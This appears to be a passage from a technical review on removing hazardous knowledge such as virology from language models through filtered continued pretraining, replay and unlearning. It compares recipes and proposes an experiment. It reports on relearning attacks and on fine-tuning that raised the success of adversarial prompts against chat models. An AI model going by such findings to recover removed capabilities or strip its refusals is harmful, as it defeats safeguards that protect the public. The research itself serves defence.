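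Filters that keep or remove whole documents can also miss short stretches of text inside otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn a capability from these, according to Rathi and Radford. Glarou and Jaggi compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical tokens, both at a filtering rate of 20%. In their billion-parameter model, removing tokens raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for removing documents. The document-filtered model had evidently learned a good deal of medicine from the documents that remained. Removing tokens also did more damage to the model's performance on biology, where the loss rose by 1.01 instead of 0.44.

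A token filter can leave a medical term in the text but skip it when computing the loss, or it can replace the term with a placeholder, as in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison. The placeholder seems safer for forgetting. If the term stays visible, the features that represent it still help the model predict the ordinary words that follow, so they would stay in use. No experiment has compared the two options in a continued run.

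Before starting a long run, the developer can estimate the leak by having a careful reader or a stronger model check a random sample of the filtered text. At a leak of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten from the removed domain. A second filter also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two filters that each miss a fifth of the domain would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but two keyword lists tend to miss the same documents.

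### Related texts that carry the same facts

A model can learn about the removed domain from some texts outside it. A news report, a patent or a veterinary manual may state the same fact about a virus as a virology paper. A filter that classifies documents by their main subject will keep all three.

One possible remedy is to remove the neighboring subjects as well, which Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia. They trained 254-million-parameter models to be ignorant of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss.

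| Test articles | Biology removed | Neighboring subjects also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% less | 67% less |

The stricter filter reduced the models' knowledge of biology only slightly further and greatly damaged their knowledge of neighboring subjects. It also did little to slow relearning. The models matched the unfiltered model's biology loss after training on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 million under the looser filter.

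In the chess experiments, when Marosi and Antal stopped training on positions closely related to check (those in which a careless move would expose the king), the support $\tau$ fell by 63%. Removing random sets of 29% and 16% of all positions reduced it by only 33% and 19%. Closely related material therefore provides much of the support, so a filter that looks for statements of the domain's facts in documents on any subject should do better than one that removes whole neighboring fields.

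Related text might preserve more of the removed domain in a continued run than these experiments show. The Wikipedia models never learned biology, so they had no biology features for a chemistry article to keep in use, whereas a released model has them. This is a reason to remove passages that repeat the domain's facts, but removing all of biology would defeat the purpose.

### Replay from the model's own samples

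A developer without the original corpus can generate replay text with the model itself. Marek and colleagues prompt a frozen copy of the model with only the start-of-document token, then sample each token from the copy's probabilities. The texts resemble the model's training data.

The experiment used a 205-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned from the web text. Replaying that text during fine-tuning prevented most of the forgetting, and replaying the model's own samples worked about as well.

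Replay worked best in the form of a penalty on changed predictions. At each position in a replayed text, the penalty compares the old model's probabilities with the new model's over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{replay}}=\sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the new text plus this penalty multiplied by a constant, which was 10 in the mathematics test. On the model's own samples, ordinary next-token training gives the same gradient on average, but with more noise, because it uses only the sampled token.

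Both methods aim to preserve everything the old model knows, including the removed domain. A model trained on virology will write about it roughly as often as the subject appeared in its training text. Marek and colleagues sampled text from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a public chat model, and one of the three examples they print begins with the title of a randomized controlled trial. If 5% of the samples belong to the removed domain and samples make up a fifth of the training text, the samples add removed-domain text equal to 1% of the training text.

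The samples therefore have to go through the filter, just like replayed text from the original corpus. This should be enough for ordinary next-token training. If the model names a dangerous virus in a sample, the filter can delete the passage, so the model never trains on it.

Filtering protects less well against the penalty. Suppose a harmless sample contains the words "the outbreak was caused by" and continues with "contaminated water". The old model may have given the name of a virus a probability of 0.30 at that point, even though the name isn't in the sample. If the new model gives it only 0.10, that term alone adds $0.30\times\ln3=0.33$ to the penalty, and training pushes the probability back up. The filter can't prevent this, because it checks only the words in the sample. A developer who wants the model to forget should prefer next-token training on filtered text, or at least leave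 out the removed domain's vocabulary when computing the penalty. None of this has been tested directly, since Marek and colleagues never tried to exclude a subject.

Their experiment with the Llama model also shows a risk of using replay without the penalty. They taught the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and used either its own samples or text from OLMo 3's training data as replay. With the penalty, both kinds of text almost eliminated the drop in scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Without it, next-token training on the OLMo text caused a larger drop than using no replay. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar collection of text on top of Verilog.

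When a released model's training data are secret, any filtered web corpus is unfamiliar to it in the same sense. Training on that corpus can displace abilities meant to be kept as well as the removed domain.

### How much retained text to replay

Kyle O'Brien, who also led the study of filtered models and biological threats, has written in online comments that safety researchers often leave out replay when they fine-tune a model or continue its pretraining. Their models then tend to lose coherence and forget earlier abilities. If the new text is narrow, such as thousands of similar synthetic documents, it contains no examples of other kinds of writing. The model can get better at those documents while its general writing gets worse, because no gradient corrects the decline.

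A filtered run on broad web text has less of this problem because most of its text is ordinary writing. Replay is mainly needed for abilities that only the old corpus covered, such as code, mathematics or other languages. O'Brien suggests that when the original data are secret, one can probably assume they included most of Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages.

Developers have used widely different amounts of replay. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% when switching from one English corpus to another and 25% when switching to German. They also mention two later projects that used their techniques, one with 60% replay over 50 billion tokens and the other with 30% over 6 trillion. In *Replay on Demand*, the runs with the most replay used 50 to 65%.

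A high share of replay slows learning of the new text. With 50% replay, final loss was 2.54 on SlimPajama instead of 2.50, and 1.22 on German instead of 1.11. This matters little to a developer who has no particular interest in the new text. The stronger objection is that training on familiar text changes the model less, so a run with a lot of replay may preserve the removed domain.

A reasonable starting mix is 5 to 25% filtered replay, drawn mostly from sources the new corpus lacks, with the rest made up of retained text the model has not seen. This range comes from experiments on preventing forgetting, so it is only a guess when the aim is to cause it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appear very early in training, so short pilot runs can narrow the range. The pilots should track both the removed domain and the retained abilities.

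*Replay on Demand* offers a way to choose which texts to replay. It measures forgetting of a text $x$ as the rise in its loss since the start of the run:

$$\rho(x)=\ell_{\text{now}}(x)-\ell_{\text{start}}(x)$$

It then uses this rise to decide when to replay old data. In a filtered run, the same rule would favour replaying text for retained abilities that are getting worse. But if the run is working, the texts with the largest rise will be virology papers that the filter missed, and the rule would replay those first. The developer would have to inspect the highest-scoring texts before replaying them, and could use the same list to find missed papers and remove them from the rest of the training text.

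## The cost in general capability and how to compare recipes

A developer who makes a model forget one domain also has to check what else the model has lost, and its loss on old text is a poor measure of that. The table shows Ibrahim and colleagues' final results on the Pile and 13 English benchmarks. The continued runs rewarmed the learning rate to its original peak and decayed it again.

| Model | Pile loss | Benchmark average |
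|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, start | 1.75 | 43.45 |
| after SlimPajama | 1.98 | 47.53 |
| trained only on SlimPajama | 2.08 | 45.37 |
| 405 million parameters, start | 2.17 | 33.95 |
| after SlimPajama | 2.44 | 34.93 |
| after German | 3.56 | 29.20 |
| after German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 32.48 |
| trained only on German | 3.97 | 27.74 |

The large model got worse at predicting the Pile but better at 12 of the 13 tests. The exception was a set of mathematics questions, on which it lost 0.9 points. Judged by its loss on the Pile, the model had moved 70% of the way towards one that never trained on that data, yet its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 41.9% to 57.9%. A rise in loss can therefore reflect changes in style and subject mix more than lost knowledge.

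In the German run, by contrast, the English average and the Pile loss agree. The small model's English average fell by 4.75 points, which is 76% of the distance to the model trained only on German, and its Pile loss moved 77% of the corresponding distance.

These outcomes differ mainly because SlimPajama is full of the English prose and general facts that the benchmarks test, while the German corpus has almost none. With 25% replay, the model kept about two thirds of the points it would otherwise have lost. SlimPajama also seems to suit the benchmarks better than the Pile, since the large model trained on SlimPajama alone scored higher than the one trained on the Pile alone. The large model had also seen only about 30 tokens per parameter at the start, so it still had a lot to learn from another 300 billion.

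A filtered web corpus is closer to SlimPajama than to German, so the benchmark average may well hold steady or rise. This is less certain for a recent model that has trained on trillions of tokens and finished on carefully chosen text, because ordinary web pages could lower its scores even without a filter. The unfiltered control run is therefore needed here too. If the control gains four points and the filtered model gains three, the filter has lowered the score by a point, although both models improved.

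Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the differences among the small English models, which span only 1.2 points, are mostly noise. Some tests can't show much damage because the model already scores near chance. The large model started at 27.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

### Tests of training on retained data alone

Nobody seems to have published a direct test that varies the learning rate in continued pretraining on filtered text and measures both the removed domain and general ability. Marosi and Antal came close when they stopped training models on particular skills, but they didn't compare learning rates. Rathi and Radford report that most of the gains from filtering medical text come early in training. This suggests that filtering achieves much less when it starts late, and in continued pretraining it starts very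 late.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tested retained-only training on smaller problems, using two small networks, neither of them a transformer. One predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and the other sorted CIFAR-100 pictures into 100 classes. The researchers set aside about a tenth of the training data as candidates for deletion. In each run, they trained a network on the retained data plus a random half of the candidates, then continued on the retained data alone. An auditor was given the final network, its initial weights and the order of the data, and had to guess which candidates the network had trained on.

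The researchers convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on a quantity called $\varepsilon$. Let $X$ be the network after unlearning and $Y$ a network trained without the deleted data. The strictest form of the guarantee requires, for every possible set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[X\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y\in S]$$

and the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon=0$, nobody could tell the two apart. A high lower bound means that the deleted data left traces.

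| Network | Further training on retained data | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 8 epochs, constant rate of 0.1 | 16.06 |
| CIFAR-100, random images deleted | 50 epochs, peak rate of 0.1 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100, mostly whole classes deleted | 50 epochs, peak rate of 0.1 | 84 |

Both networks used stochastic gradient descent, an optimizer that doesn't rescale each weight's gradient, so a rate of 0.1 has no direct equivalent in AdamW. The Shakespeare network had trained at the same rate for 15 epochs (passes over the data), and eight more without the deleted passages didn't erase them. For the image network, weight decay alone would have left about two thirds of the old weights if the learning rate averaged half its peak. The bounds pool evidence from 100 guesses per run for Shakespeare and 3,000 for the images, so a bound of 84 doesn't mean every picture left a strong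 trace.

Deleting mostly whole classes is closest to removing a domain. In that setting, the researchers also tried a method that interleaves training on retained images with steps against the deleted ones. One version recognized only 2.7% of the deleted images but still had a bound of 18, so traces of those images remained in its weights.

Language-model researchers usually include retained-only training as a baseline but don't tune it. In *FAME* (2025), a benchmark built on fictional actors, the baseline is one more epoch on the retained set, with the same learning rate (2e-5) and cosine schedule as the fine-tuning that taught the models the material. Such a baseline can't show what a learning rate chosen to cause forgetting would do.

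In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on medical instructions alone, then tested them with attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. Attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning in 15 of 16 comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts rose from 18.1% to 60.3%.

Those models had probably lost some of their habit of refusing, which is different from losing knowledge of a domain. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. The result still matters in practice, because a developer who continues training a finished chat model may remove its refusals long before its knowledge of virology. It would be safer to start from the base model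 and repeat the safety training afterwards.

### What a higher learning rate costs

Without a sweep on filtered text, the best evidence on how forgetting and damage to general capability grow together comes from unlearning studies. Unlearning methods train directly against the removed material, so their results are useful for estimating the general shape of the trade-off but not much help in estimating its size in a filtered run.

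In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove ability in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model that they had trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted examples. Each run lasted 50 steps. One version changed all the weights, while the other changed only 96 of the 112 attention matrices, chosen by a score that estimates how closely each matrix is tied to the unwanted ability.

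| Weights changed | Learning rate | Removed mathematics | Other mathematics | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | | 30.0% | 38.5% | 73.4% |
| selected | 3e-6 | 27.3% | 39.5% | 73.4% |
| selected | 5e-6 | 24.7% | 38.0% | 74.2% |
| selected | 1e-5 | 18.7% | 35.5% | 71.1% |
| selected | 1.5e-5 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 22.7% |
| all | 3e-6 | 28.0% | 40.0% | 71.9% |
| all | 5e-6 | 14.7% | 28.0% | 67.2% |
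| all | 7e-6 | 0% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

When only the selected weights could change, raising the learning rate from 3e-6 to 1e-5 increased forgetting from 2.7 to 11.3 points. Losses elsewhere also rose, to 3.0 points on other mathematics and 2.3 on GSM8K. Raising the rate by another 50% made the model unusable. When all the weights could change, almost no range of learning rates was useful. At 5e-6 the model lost 15.3 points on the removed subjects and 10.5 on the others, and at 7e-6 it could do almost nothing.

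A filtered run has no gradient pushing the model away from anything, so it should collapse only at far higher learning rates. Its useful range may still be narrow. Here, a factor of 1.4 in learning rate separated substantial forgetting from collapse, so a sweep that doubles the rate at each step could miss the best setting.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also tried adding ordinary training on retained mathematics to the full-weight version. At a strength that preserved the other abilities, the score on the removed subjects fell only from 30.0% to 29.3%. Training on the retained problems apparently protected performance on the removed ones. Retained biology could do the same for virology, and in a filtered run nothing would counteract that protection.

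MMLU, the broad benchmark, showed little of the damage. The full-weight run at 5e-6 lowered the model's score on neighboring mathematics by 10.5 points but lowered its MMLU score only from 38.1% to 37.6%, so a developer who checked MMLU alone would have approved the run.

### Damage close to the removed subject

Damage to factual knowledge is concentrated in the same way. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked it questions increasingly distant from that subject. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after unlearning with NPO and PDU, two common methods that train against the unwanted facts.

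| Questions about | Before | After NPO | After PDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | 44.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| closely related topics | 36.0% | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| more distant topics | 47.6% | 38.0% | 34.0% |
| general knowledge | 86% | 85% | 87% |

After NPO, the model had lost 64% of its correct answers about the shuttle, 42% on closely related topics, 20% on more distant ones and about 1% on general knowledge. But RMU, a method that scrambles internal activations, eliminated the correct answers about the shuttle without affecting the related topics.

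Measured forgetting also depended on how the question was asked. After NPO, the model recalled only 16% of the removed facts when asked directly, but it still got 92% right when given a fact and asked which event it belonged to. A test that uses only one kind of question can badly overstate how much the model has forgotten.

In these runs, the retained training questions came from an older dataset. Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on a new set with many questions close to the boundary, including some about the shuttle's other flights. With a simple method that raises the loss on unwanted facts and lowers it on retained ones, the average score on retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. The model also forgot more of the unwanted facts. NPO's retained score didn't improve, but the simple method's gains still add to the case for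 keeping text on neighboring subjects in a filtered corpus.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain why the damage gathers near the removed material. In linear regression, they apply gradient ascent to one deleted example $x_f$ and compare the result with a model retrained without it. With many training examples, the extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$ is approximately

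$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answers, and $c$ depends on the deleted example and the number and size of the steps. If all inputs have length 1, the inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the two examples. The extra error is therefore nine times as large for an example with a cosine of 0.9 as for one with a cosine of 0.3. In a test on handwritten digits, deleting the nines harmed performance on the digits that the network represented most similarly to a nine.

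They also analyze a method that assigns random labels to the deleted examples while training on the retained ones. In the limit, the model agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example. It can still be wrong on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones, because the retained data don't determine its answers there.

Filtered continued pretraining never trains the model towards wrong answers about virology, so it avoids this cause of damage. It should harm neighboring subjects less than gradient ascent does, though no experiment has tested this. Dolgova and Stich measure damage relative to a retrained model, which leaves out the loss in biology that filtering causes even when a model is trained from scratch. The developer should also test with new biology questions, since good results on text from the training corpus don't guarantee good results on anything else.

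### What the alternatives cost

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) presents the method that competes most directly with a filtered continued run. An initial experiment shows why matching outputs isn't enough. The researchers fine-tuned a model that had learned both wanted and unwanted material until its predictions were almost identical to those of a model never trained on the unwanted material. The fine-tuned model then relearned that material much faster than the never-trained model did. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same predictions relearned it about as slowly as the never-trained model.

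Their method, UNDO, therefore damages the weights on purpose. The developer first suppresses the unwanted capability with an ordinary unlearning method. Next, the developer makes a copy of the suppressed model, shrinks all its weights and adds random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Finally, the damaged copy trains to reproduce the suppressed model's predictions on ordinary text. This step, called distillation, restores the wanted abilities but not the unwanted one, because the suppressed model no longer displays it.

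The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model survives. Raising it slows relearning but lengthens the repair. Lee and colleagues tested this on models of about 100 million parameters, removing Korean from a bilingual model and multiplication and division from an arithmetic model. At its strongest, UNDO produced models as resistant to relearning as those trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% as many training steps. With about 30% as many steps, the models had roughly half the resistance.

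Those percentages leave out the computation the suppressed model needs to make predictions for the copy to imitate on every batch. If the two models are the same size, this adds about a third to the computation, because a forward pass takes about half as much as a backward pass. By that estimate, the strongest setting uses 80 to 107% of the computation of a full run. The method has a clearer advantage in labeling, because the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to classify every document.

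A larger test used Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters, and questions related to biological and cyber weapons. With $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, the model relearned more slowly after UNDO than after plain unlearning, but its average MMLU result was 4.88% lower. The researchers think they stopped the repair too early, since the repair text was only 0.015% of the size of the original corpus.

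Without noise, UNDO damages the model by shrinking every weight by the same proportion, which weight decay does gradually. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 leaves each weight at 75% of its value. At the batch size Ibrahim and colleagues used, a continued run with a weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine learning-rate schedule from 3e-4 to 3e-5 would need about 40 billion tokens to shrink the weights as much. UNDO shrinks them in one step and uses its compute for the repair. A continued run repairs the retained abilities while the weights shrink, but unlike UNDO, it never suppresses the unwanted capability first.

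| Approach | Training compared with a full run | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering from scratch | 100% | the standard for the others |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% of the steps | equal to filtering in small synthetic tests |
| UNDO, moderate setting | about 30% of the steps | about half that of filtering |
| Continued run of 100 billion filtered tokens | 18% for the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues | unmeasured |

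Filtering from scratch also does the least harm to general capability. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model, it lowered the loss on retained text by 0.02, presumably because the model spent more of its training on such text. Adding occasional steps of gradient ascent on the removed documents throughout pretraining made the filtered model far more resistant to relearning. It then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to reach the unfiltered model's loss on them, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. With the added steps, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone.

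Starting these steps after 60% of pretraining made relearning even harder, although a model with 521 million parameters lost more biology and general ability. So a few such steps could plausibly help in a continued run too. But the developer would then be training against the removed domain, which filtered continued pretraining is meant to avoid.

### A proposed test on a small budget

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. It would measure how much forgetting each recipe achieves for a given loss of capability, using models small enough that it is practical to train a reference model without the removed domain.

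The developer trains two models with 500 million parameters, each on 40 billion tokens of educational web text, one with medical text included and one with it filtered out. This is 80 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as in the models of Tice and colleagues. The unfiltered model is the starting checkpoint and the filtered one is the reference. Each continued run then trains on 10 billion tokens of text that neither model has seen, a quarter of the original training length.

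| Peak learning rate | Medical text put back in | Filtered runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| final rate of the original run, held constant | none | 1 | 1 |
| half the original peak | none | 1 | 1 |
| original peak | none | 2 | 2 |
| twice the original peak | none | 1 | 1 |
| original peak | 0.1% of tokens | 1 | shared |
| original peak | 1% of tokens | 1 | shared |

Every rewarmed run uses the plateau schedule described earlier and decays the learning rate over the last 20% of its steps. Each of the six rewarmed runs with the first random seed and no medical text put back also has a second copy that continues at the peak learning rate to the end. Comparing the two copies isolates the effect of decay and takes only 2 billion extra tokens per run. The duplicate runs at the original peak use a different seed.

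Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 per model. If cost is proportional to parameters times tokens, the whole experiment would cost about $1,000. Small models use GPUs less efficiently, so $2,000 is a safer budget.

Models of this size score near chance on many tests. Glarou and Jaggi avoid that problem by measuring the loss on the text of the correct answer, and the same measure would work here. The developer should compute it separately for medicine, biology, mathematics, code, and general knowledge. Checking written answers to questions in several forms would also be useful, because Zhou, Jiang and colleagues found that an update can make a model's worked solutions less likely while making the final answers more likely.

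For the relearning check, the developer trains a copy of each finished model on medical articles and counts the tokens $T$ it needs to match the starting checkpoint on medical questions whose answers the articles don't contain. Lee and colleagues repeat such tests at several learning rates and keep the result most favorable to the attacker, which guards against an unlucky choice of rate. The relearning ratio compares the run with the reference:

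$$R=\frac{T_{\text{run}}}{T_{\text{ref}}}$$

The score is 0 for the starting checkpoint and 1 for a model that relearns as slowly as one that never knew medicine. A second check is to train on harmless questions worded like the medical ones, as Yoon and colleagues did for authors' names.

To choose among recipes, the developer fixes a permitted capability loss $b$ before looking at any results. A recipe qualifies if

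$$\max_k\left(L_k^{\text{after}}-L_k^{\text{start}}\right)\le b$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on correct answers for retained ability $k$. The maximum matters because an average could hide the ruin of one ability, such as programming. For biology, the comparison should be with the reference instead of the start. Among the recipes that qualify, the developer picks the one with the highest $R$. If two are closer than the runs with different seeds, the lower peak is the safer choice.

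*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses a similar limit, stopping each unlearning method once its validation accuracy has fallen by more than 3%. In a filtered run, the limit should apply only to the model the developer would release, after any decay has undone the temporary damage.

Here is how the choice might look, with invented results:

| Recipe | Largest rise in loss on a retained ability | Relearning ratio |
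|---|---|---|
| Constant low rate | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Half the original peak, decayed | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Original peak, decayed | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Original peak, decayed, 1% medical text | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Twice the original peak, decayed | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Original peak, no decay | 0.14 | 0.33 |

With $b=0.05$ nats, which allows the typical probability of a correct answer to fall by about 5%, the developer would choose the original peak with decay. With a limit of 0.10, they would choose twice the peak. The run without decay has the highest ratio, but it exceeds both limits, and general damage may partly explain why it relearns slowly. When the run at twice the peak exceeds the limit and the run at the original peak is well below it, a run at about 1.4 times the original peak is worth adding.

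UNDO gave about half the resistance of filtering for about 30% of the training steps. At that rate, a continued run a quarter as long as pretraining would need a ratio of roughly 0.4 to compete, so 0.24 would be disappointing. This threshold is only approximate, because the two measures differ and UNDO's figures come from removing half of a model's training text.

If the best recipe passes, the developer can repeat it on the matched 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, with discussion of AI as the removed domain. A filtered run and its control, each a quarter as long as the original training, would together cost about $18,000, half the price of training a new filtered model.
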